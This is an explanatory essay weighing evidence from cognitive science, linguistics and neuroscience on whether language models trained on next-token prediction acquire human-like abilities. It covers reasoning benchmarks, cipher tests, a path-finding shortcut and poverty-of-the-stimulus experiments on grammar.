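# Can next-token prediction reproduce human intelligence? The evidence from cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience

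## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their developers first train a network to predict the text in a huge collection of books, web pages and computer code, and the systems' other abilities build on that stage. Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns to predict what people write also acquires the abilities people used in writing it, such as grammar, knowledge of the world and reasoning. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because "prediction is enough" can mean several things, and a finding that undermines one of them may not affect another.

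### How a network learns to predict

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives the tokens so far and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text.

During training on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat", the network might give "mat" a probability of 0.2 after "The cat sat on the". The loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22 nats. With a probability of 1, the loss would be 0, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. An algorithm then shifts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, slightly in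 the direction that lowers the loss.

For a longer text the losses add up. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out the standard definition, which for one text of $K$ tokens comes to

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1})$$

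where $x_k$ is the $k$-th token. Many texts begin alike and go on differently, so the lowest average loss comes from probabilities that match the frequencies: if "mat" follows in 40 percent of cases, 0.4 is the best number to give it. The formula has no term for truth or good reasoning. If a network acquires these during this stage, it does so because they help with prediction.

To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

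### What happens after pretraining

Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions in the same style. In post-training, developers train the same network further on demonstrations of good answers, human ratings, and tasks whose results a program can check. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can remove it like a filter to recover the original predictor.

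After training, the weights normally stay fixed. The context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, contains the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any notes or documents the product fetches from outside storage.

Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a plain version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its engineers took a base model and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for following the required layout. The engineers then measured how far each reward $r_i$ lay from the average of its group:

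$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the reward is 1 or 0 and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a successful attempt scores about +1.7 and a failed one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. It doesn't grade the intermediate steps or use a human solution as a target, whereas in pretraining the target at every position is the token the author wrote.

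Models that learn in this way to write out intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models. Many products also connect the model to tools. In Lin's example, a model that could query databases of genetic information scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) therefore write in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that it is often factually incorrect to describe current models as trained only to predict the next token. They add that the vast majority of the data and computation still goes into pretraining.

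### Three claims

The *text-only claim* is that predicting text at sufficient scale produces every ability human intelligence draws on. The *extended claim* is that a text predictor gains all these abilities once developers add reinforcement learning, images, tools and external memory. The *same-mechanism claim* is that models match human abilities and produce them the way people do. Predictions of artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities (definitions differ), require only the extended claim to be true.

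People who expect much from prediction start from Murray Shanahan's observation, quoted in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), that a great many tasks that demand intelligence can be framed as predicting the next token. Sceptics doubt that success at such tasks carries over to unfamiliar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly contest in abstract puzzles, concludes from the 2025 systems that machine reasoning still depends on what the training covered, while people can generalise far beyond what they know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a separate doubt, that a model that predicts well may still be bad at planning.

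DeepSeek's experiment shows why the first two claims need separate evidence. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. By the end, it solved 77.9 percent, well above the average human competitor. Someone who tested only the base model could have reported a serious failure of text prediction, but that result would have had no bearing on the extended claim.

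Defenders of the text-only claim can always answer that a larger model would have succeeded, so failures that persist as models grow are stronger evidence against it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) once seemed to provide such a failure. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score stayed near 34 percent between 2020 and early 2024, while developers scaled up base models more than 10,000-fold. A preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with more computation, and later reasoning models passed the human level. This is further evidence against the text-only claim, because scores rose sharply with reasoning models and not with larger base models.

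Equal scores also do not show that models and people use the same mechanism. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models 480 puzzles of the ARC type, but simpler, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. With the grids written as numbers and programming tools available, o3 got 75.6 percent right, compared with 73 percent for people who worked from pictures. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 percent for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 found it by listing the least common number codes, sorting them and taking the second smallest.

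Beger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is limited because nobody has checked whether people would take similar shortcuts if they too worked from digits. They also could not classify about 19 percent of the human rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) went somewhat further, though they did not test the leading commercial systems. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. Still, independent errors at about Qwen's rate would leave only about 1 percent of puzzles fully solved, so the model probably did have the rule for some of them. Inside the models, puzzles clustered by operation (recolouring, removing, moving) more than by concepts such as "inside and outside". Without matching data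 from people, this is at most a hint of a difference in mechanism.

### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work of the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, what someone knows or can do in principle, from performance, what they show on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. They define both terms for machines without using the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

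A language model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. Models long had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that the model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to its letters. A model asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English may choose the wrong one even though it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) therefore proposes to look for competence in the probabilities and for performance in the prompted answers. Comparisons with people can also mislead if the conditions are unequal. In one comparison, people did better than models on deeply nested sentences, but the people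 had received instructions and practice and the models had not. Millière and Rathkopf recount that when Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The distinction also affects how to interpret DeepSeek's 15.6 percent. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) set the first two tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's answers to a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, with no change to the weights. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. The base model already had much of the ability it seemed to lack, but seldom started to use it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a smaller study, examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after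 reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

This only partly supports the text-only claim. "Okay" worked because it opened 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo's training text. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that text and retrained the model, "Chicken" became an effective opening too. The base model learned by prediction, but partly from worked reasoning that other models produced. If those models owed their skill to reinforcement learning, text prediction alone would not fully explain the base model's skill. Reinforcement learning can also add to what a base model can do. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains beyond the base model when pretraining had included only a little of a task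 and the practice problems were just at the limit of the model's ability.

If used too freely, the idea of hidden competence would protect any claim from any result, since one can always imagine an obstacle. Grzankowski and colleagues reasonably suggest that a failure should lower our confidence that a model has an ability, unless an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. In practice, this means identifying the suspected obstacle and removing it, as Lampinen did with his examples. When a model succeeds, researchers should likewise identify any suspected shortcut and remove it.

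### Levels of explanation, and what each field adds

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to both minds and models.

| Level | Question | Evidence about people | Evidence about language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Comparison of behaviour with an ideal solution | The training objective; departures from an ideal solution |
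| Algorithmic | By what procedure and with what representations? | Reaction times, error patterns, similarity judgements | Error patterns, similarity judgements |
| Implementation | In what hardware? | Recordings from neurons, brain scans | Measurements of artificial neurons and interventions on them |

Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition, which is why the order of the items makes no difference to the bill. One register may add in decimal digits and another in binary, and either procedure could run on gears or on chips. The same-mechanism claim is about the procedure, which is Marr's middle level, so it can't be refuted just by pointing out that a model runs on silicon, or supported just by the model's correct answers. A model that adds by a general method no human uses would count against the claim, but as Millière and Rathkopf argue, that model could still be fully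 competent at addition. A table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it fails on new numbers.

Linguistics, cognitive science and neuroscience provide different kinds of test. Linguists ask what a learner can pick up from which input. With a language model they can control that input, for example by deleting a construction from the training text and checking whether the model still masters it. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished abilities from shortcuts, for instance by changing a problem's surface while keeping its structure, or by building cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Neuroscientists find out which abilities can survive the loss of others. If brain damage removes one ability and spares another, the second does not depend on the first in that adult brain. Such evidence is one reason to separate knowledge of a language's rules (formal competence)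 from the ability to use language for reasoning and action (functional competence), but it does not settle whether a machine could acquire the two together.

### The word "just"

A simple objective can produce a complicated system, so calling a model "just a next-token predictor" does not show that it cannot really think. People often make this argument without applying any of the tests above. Hussain and colleagues use the mocking name "Justaism" for objections that call a model "just" something without saying which capacity it lacks. By the same logic, they reply, people are just "next-child producers", because evolution selected for reproductive success. This analogy rebuts the objection but is not evidence that models think. Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have favoured cognition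 more than prediction does.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it predicts tokens" makes "it reasons" superfluous only if the two explanations compete and the first is better. Often they don't compete. A description of someone's neurons does not show that she failed to add two numbers, and continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is itself an arithmetic task. A given model may still have failed to learn arithmetic, but we can't determine that from its training objective. The two kinds of explanation do compete in some cases, such as when a model reports feelings. The many human descriptions of feelings in its training data plausibly explain the report by themselves.

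So the objection has to name a specific ability that next-token prediction cannot reproduce. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* names planning, and *ARC Prize 2025* names generalisation beyond what training covered. Experimenters can test for both.

The opposite mistake is to infer an ability from fluent text. People readily credit even simple machines with thought, a tendency psychologists call the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot. Lin adds that post-training and chat interfaces encourage a first-person, socially reassuring style, which makes a model sound as if it has beliefs and intentions, whether or not it has any. He recommends asking which tasks a system performs reliably, and under what conditions. A clear explanation of a rule is weak evidence that a model can apply it. Working from pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of Beger's puzzles but produced the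 right grid for only 29.2 percent.

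## What learning to predict text requires and what it leaves out

The main argument for the text-only claim is that perfectly predicting human text would require a model of whatever produced it. When people write, they draw on grammar, facts about the world, and their own beliefs and desires. Each reduction in the training loss should therefore push a network towards a model of these things, and the network would acquire the abilities people used in writing as a by-product of learning to predict.

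### The argument from the objective

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reported experiments in which a reader guessed a hidden passage letter by letter. In one passage, the reader got 89 of 129 letters right on the first guess. Nobody could do that well from letter frequencies alone, so the reader must have been using spelling, grammar and the sense of the passage. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences, without telling it anything about word classes. Through this training, its internal states came to separate nouns from verbs, and living things from objects.

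Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known modern example in 2023. He described a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page, and argued that whoever can predict the name must have understood the plot.

A training algorithm gives the culprit's name much less weight than a reader does. In a 100,000-token novel with five equally likely suspects, solving the case raises the probability of the right name from 0.2 to nearly 1, which reduces the total loss by ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Predicting the author's style slightly better, by 0.001 nats per token, reduces it by 100 nats. Understanding the plot also helps predict many earlier sentences, so its full benefit is larger than 1.6 nats. But a network can lower its loss in many ways, some of which require no understanding of plots.

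*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites a 2022 finding that language models predict web text better than people do, but cautions that this may be because the models have more general knowledge. A model could therefore predict text better than people by remembering more, without matching them at thinking.

The premise that perfect prediction needs a model of what produced the text is also too strong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, mentions the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret random key of the same length. A person wrote the message and encoded it by a simple procedure, but without the key, the best possible predictor gives every letter of the coded text the same probability and needs no model of the message. A model of the writer's thinking improves prediction only where that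 thinking affects the text, and much of it has little effect. A mathematician publishes a proof without the failed attempts that came before it, and hardly anyone writes down how they keep a bicycle upright.

Defenders can reply that, by the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities. Some next-token predictor therefore exists that reproduces the distribution exactly, including the parts that took planning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* accepts this but points out that it concerns only what a network could express with the right weights. It doesn't show whether training on a finite collection of text finds those weights.

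So the argument gives a reason to expect some useful internal models, and experiments have found some, but we can't use it to work out which abilities will develop. If learning to predict text shaped these systems, it should also have left traces in how they do unrelated tasks, and researchers can test for those traces.

### Why probable answers come out better

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such traces in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression means producing text one token at a time.) They ask what problem a system developed to solve, then look for quirks that the problem would explain, much as biologists trace human back pain to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Ku and colleagues present this work as an example of analysis at Marr's computational level.

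The clearest test uses ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same rule decodes every message, whatever the shift, so someone who can decode one should be able to decode them all. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences with a shift of 13 and told it the shift. It decoded 51 percent correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13 percent when the answer was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

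Bayes' rule explains why a predictor would behave like this. The probability of an answer, given the coded text, is proportional to a product:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text. If a model had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would make no difference. If the model has only partly mastered it, several answers remain possible and the more probable text has an advantage.

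One of the test sentences ended with "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Suppose the coded letters alone led GPT-4 to favour "owl" over "own" by nine to one, but the rest of the sentence made "own" a thousand times as probable as "owl". The combined odds would favour "own" by about 111 to 1. The numbers are illustrative, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models do this calculation internally. When the researchers replaced one word in each of their ordinary sentences with an unlikely one like this, both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 gave the expected word more often than the correct one.

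The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of ordinary sentences at a shift of 1 and 76 percent at a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used, but 2 percent at a shift of 2. It also decoded at least half at a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers. On all other shifts it scored below 3 percent. At a shift of 10, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, instead of the message.

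The way words are split into tokens can't easily explain these results, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9 percent of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Sorting tasks also support the frequency account. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order 80 percent of the time and into reverse order 32 percent of the time, and alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in web text. Ascending and descending order for numbers are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 percent on those tasks. However, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which doesn't fit the frequency account because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined.

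*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning removes the effect, using o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. Much of the dependence on common tasks disappeared. GPT-4 had formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly only 3 percent of the time, while o1-preview did so 99.9 percent of the time. But o1-preview still did better when the correct answer was a probable one. It also used more tokens to work out improbable answers, which suggests that they were harder for it. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks more difficult, for example by having every word in a list to be sorted begin with "i", o1-preview again did better on the common version of a task than on the rare one.

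Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a similar test on GPT-4o using ordinary English words and nonsense words. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, but it listed the letter substitutions before answering.

| Model and date | Cipher | Probable answers correct | Improbable answers correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Shift of 13 | 51% | 13% | McCoy and colleagues |
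| o1-preview, 2024 | Letter shift | 92% | 47% | McCoy and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | Shift of 3 | 100% | 28% | Musawi and Lu |
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | Shift of 6 | 80% | 40% | Musawi and Lu |
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | Shift of 9 | 68% | 32% | Musawi and Lu |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorised pairs of words and their coded forms. McCoy's account explains it equally well, and nonsense words may also split into more awkward tokens. Another of Musawi and Lu's results is harder to explain by memorisation, because GPT-4o could state the rule in full and still fail to apply it. When they asked it for a table of letter substitutions along with the answer, every readable table was correct, but with a shift of 9 it got only 2 percent of the English texts right (encoding and decoding combined).

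Some of the failure on rare shifts is therefore a failure of performance, not competence. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) supports this. Prompts that spelled out a procedure helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because they cued the model to continue from z to a. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at a low-effort setting. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to isolate the bias towards particular shifts. They gave small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, but each model was biased towards some shifts, which differed between models.

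McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for these models, not that the models can't handle them. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview fits this claim, since a model that has better mastered the cipher depends less on how probable the answer is. We also can't infer from a 2024 result how large the effect is in the reasoning models of 2026, and a model that can run a few lines of code can avoid the effect altogether on a task like this one. The ciphers are therefore weak evidence against the extended claim. They do count against the same-mechanism claim if we assume that a person who has learned the rule and works through it letter by letter would do about as well with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3. McCoy and colleagues make that assumption but did not test people on it.

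### A shortcut in place of a plan

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, built a task on which a network fails even after training on 200,000 examples of it. The cipher failures, by contrast, involve rare tasks and improbable answers, so more data might fix them.

The task is to find a route through a star-shaped network of numbered points. Several arms lead out from a central starting point, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of all the connections, and must write down the points along the route. A solver working forwards has to choose among the arms, but only one route leads back from the goal, so the easy solution is to trace the route backwards and then write it out forwards.

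Ordinary training discourages the network from finding this solution. When the network learns to predict the third point on a route, its input already contains the correct first and second points. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The network can then look up the one connection that leads outwards from the second point and ignore the goal. This shortcut works for every point except the first one after the start, where the network has to choose an arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

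After the network has learned the shortcut, the choice of arm is the only significant source of loss left. To choose correctly, the network has to perform every backward step correctly. Getting all but one right does not reduce the loss, so partial success cannot guide the search. If there were ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations would work. More examples would not help, because the shortcut fits them too.

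Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer (the usual architecture of language models), a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a network with a different architecture. All three fit their training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. To confirm the cause, the researchers forced the models to begin with a randomly chosen arm. The models then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there.

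Two changes to the training helped, though the second did so only sometimes. When the models had to write the route backwards, from goal to start, even those that began with random weights learned the task. The other change, "teacherless" training, replaced the correct earlier points in the input with a filler symbol, so that the model had to predict the whole route from the graph alone. In most cases this made the task too hard to learn. It worked on some easier graphs, where GPT-2 learned the points near the goal first, as expected if it had found the backward solution. The later paper *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently, but counts its successes as evidence that showing models the correct earlier points during training caused the original failure.

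The experiment shows that prediction doesn't always find the simplest procedure that solves the task, even given enough examples. It doesn't show that next-token prediction can't teach planning, because writing the route backwards is still next-token prediction. The models failed when the text gave its conclusion before the reasoning behind it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose the same problem, since an author often decides on a backstory before inventing the conflict that the reader meets first. They acknowledge that this would be hard to test.

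They also cite theoretical results by other researchers showing that a network can learn some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks when the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer. These results make the gap between what people think and what they write a more serious problem for the text-only claim. The gap matters less for the extended claim. In reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, the model continues from its own attempts rather than from a revealed correct answer, so this shortcut brings no reward when the model has chosen the wrong arm. The model can also write out the route backwards before it answers.

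### Do errors accumulate?

Even a network that has learned to predict well might fail when it has to produce something long. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of this argument, though researchers who train machines to imitate people made similar ones much earlier. If a model has a probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each step, and one wrong step ruins the result, then its chance of completing $n$ steps is

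$$P(\text{success}) = (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37 percent, and the chance of completing 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. A lower error rate delays this decline but doesn't prevent it, so the argument seems to rule out long pieces of work in principle.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If the system corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent, and 1,000 steps again succeed about 37 percent of the time. Errors may also cluster. If a model gets one step in ten wrong in a tenth of its tasks and none in the rest, it errs on 1 percent of steps overall but completes at least nine tasks in ten, however long they are. The formula also assumes that only one answer is correct, but most things can be said in many ways,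 and an unusual word choice rarely makes an answer wrong.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* distinguishes failing to carry out a plan from failing to learn one. Accumulating errors show only that a model may fail to carry out a plan, and a program that checks each step and goes back after a mistake could still recover the plan. In the path-finding task, there is no such plan to recover. The model goes wrong at the first choice and then follows the wrong arm without further error. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how the two problems can combine when a model that always continued from correct text in training has to continue from its own mistakes in use.

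Results from reasoning models don't fit the simple formula. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview wrote far more tokens for acronyms made from second letters than for ordinary acronyms, yet its accuracy was 99.9 percent compared with 100. If a solution to one of DeepSeek's competition problems took 5,000 tokens and any wrong token made it fail, the trained model's score of 77.9 percent would require fewer than one error in about 20,000 tokens. More plausibly, the model made mistakes that it corrected or that did not affect the answer.

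Searches can run even longer when something outside the model checks the results. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to guide a search for better solutions and scores the candidates automatically. On 67 mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Lin notes that such methods work less well when nobody can state clearly what counts as a good answer.

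Repairing errors therefore answers LeCun's argument only to the extent that the system can detect them. If one error in ten still goes undetected, the chance of completing 10,000 steps is again about 1 in 22,000. A system is likely to miss its own confident false statements, often called hallucinations. How long a task can be before success becomes unlikely depends on error rates and checking, which developers can improve, and not on producing the output one token at a time.

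### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues made the much more general claim that nobody can build a system with human-like cognition by training it on data about people. They argued that the computation is intractable, meaning that the time it requires grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. Their argument covers any method of learning from examples, so it would still apply to a system that had a different architecture or used reinforcement learning on human demonstrations.

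They describe a learner that can draw as many examples as it likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behaviour. It must find a program $A$, no longer than a fixed limit, whose behaviour is appropriate slightly more often than chance:

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the problem, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the subset appropriate in situation $s$. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time. The learner has to beat that rate by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may be small but must not shrink too quickly as $n$ grows. This is a very modest standard for "human-like", which makes the claimed impossibility more striking.

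The proof connects this task to another that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, an algorithm is given examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the algorithm must determine which. A learner of the kind van Rooij and colleagues describe could do this from the examples, because if it finds a program that beats chance, a perfect program must exist. A fast learner would therefore solve the problem quickly, so if the problem is intractable, no such learner can exist.

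Guerzhoy objects that $\mathcal{D}$ stands for human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. That includes distributions that have nothing to do with people, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. The proof shows that no learner can handle every such distribution, which computer scientists have essentially known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

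Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, though they have done so for years. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is small and that people do complicated calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they wrote on the paper. Otherwise the task may be impossible, for the same uninteresting reason that nobody can predict a one-time pad without the key. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the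 assumptions built into particular learning systems. Networks designed for images, for example, learn quickly from photographs because their structure suits the way photographs are organised.

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds against the proof as it stands, because we can't draw conclusions about a particular distribution from a result about the worst possible one. He doesn't claim to have shown the opposite, and nobody has proved whether human behaviour has enough structure for a machine to learn it from examples.

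## Learning grammar from examples

The longest-running debate about what a learner can get from examples is about grammar. Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children end up knowing more grammar than they could learn from the sentences they hear, so some of it must be innate. A language model starts with random weights and no grammar, so researchers can use it to test that argument.

### The poverty of the stimulus

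English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child could account for this with at least two rules. A word-order rule is to move the first auxiliary (a verb such as "is", "can" or "has"). A structural rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules usually produce the same question, but not for "The man who is tall is happy". The structural rule gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" and the word-order rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", a kind of mistake children very rarely make.

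Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out Chomsky's reasoning in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. To learn a language, a child has to find the right rule among many candidates.
2. What the child hears fits several candidates, and adults rarely supply the sentences or corrections that would eliminate the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
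4. A learner with no built-in preference among the candidates would have no reason to arrive at it.
5. So children have an innate bias towards the right rule, and the bias is specific to language.

The third premise has good support. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged about three to four and a half got 38 percent of such questions right, and older children, up to nearly six, got 80 percent. Most of the children's errors were still consistent with sentence structure, as in "Is the man who is tall is happy?"

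The second premise is less secure. By one count, fewer than 0.1 percent of the sentences adults say to children distinguish the two question rules. If sentences average five words, a child who hears ten million words could still hear up to 2,000 such examples. Other constructions may also help by showing the child that English rules generally follow structure.

The fourth premise would be false if a language model without built-in grammar learned the structural rule from what a child hears. A failure would be weaker evidence, because some other unbiased learner might succeed. The premises also don't establish the conclusion, since a bias towards nested structure might serve other kinds of thinking as well as language.

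### Surprisal as a test of grammar

A network trained only to predict text assigns probabilities to words but doesn't label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Researchers therefore compare the surprisal of a particular word across sentences that differ in one respect. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the word's probability, the same quantity used as the loss in pretraining.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, applied the method to gaps. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the object of "devoured" is missing from its usual place. Linguists call the empty place a gap and the word "what" its filler. Without the filler, the sentence fails: "I know that the lion devoured yesterday." A model that has picked up this dependency should find "yesterday" less probable after "that" than after "what", so the following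 difference should be clearly positive:

$$S(\text{yesterday} \mid \text{that the lion devoured}) - S(\text{yesterday} \mid \text{what the lion devoured})$$

If the two probabilities were 0.001 and 0.02, the surprisals would be 6.9 and 3.9 nats, a difference of 3.0. The same word follows the same verb in both sentences, so the general frequency of "yesterday" largely cancels out. A second comparison tests the reverse requirement, that a filler needs a gap. In "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday", the surprisal of "the gazelle" should be higher than in the same sentence with "that" instead of "what".

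A gap can be far from its filler, but some parts of a sentence, called islands, can't contain the gap. Nobody says "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night", although the meaning is easy to guess. If a model has learned this restriction, the word "what" should have much less effect on its predictions inside the island. Wilcox and colleagues found that their models had learned the basic dependency, including across several clauses, and most of the island restrictions. They concluded that this particular poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails.

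A network might show the same pattern because it loses track of everything in a complicated clause. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) had already tested for this in older recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running summary. Expectations about gender carried over into some islands, so the networks were not losing all information there.

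In reply, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested a harder pattern in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" contains a gap inside an island (after "talking to"), but English allows it because the sentence has another gap after "annoy". Filling the second gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon", makes the sentence ungrammatical. So after "annoy", a model should give "soon" a higher probability than "you". Lan and colleagues counted any difference in that direction as a success, however small. The best of their seven models, a version of GPT-3, succeeded on only 40.9 percent of 8,064 sentence sets. On a related pattern, "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", it succeeded on 71.6 percent.

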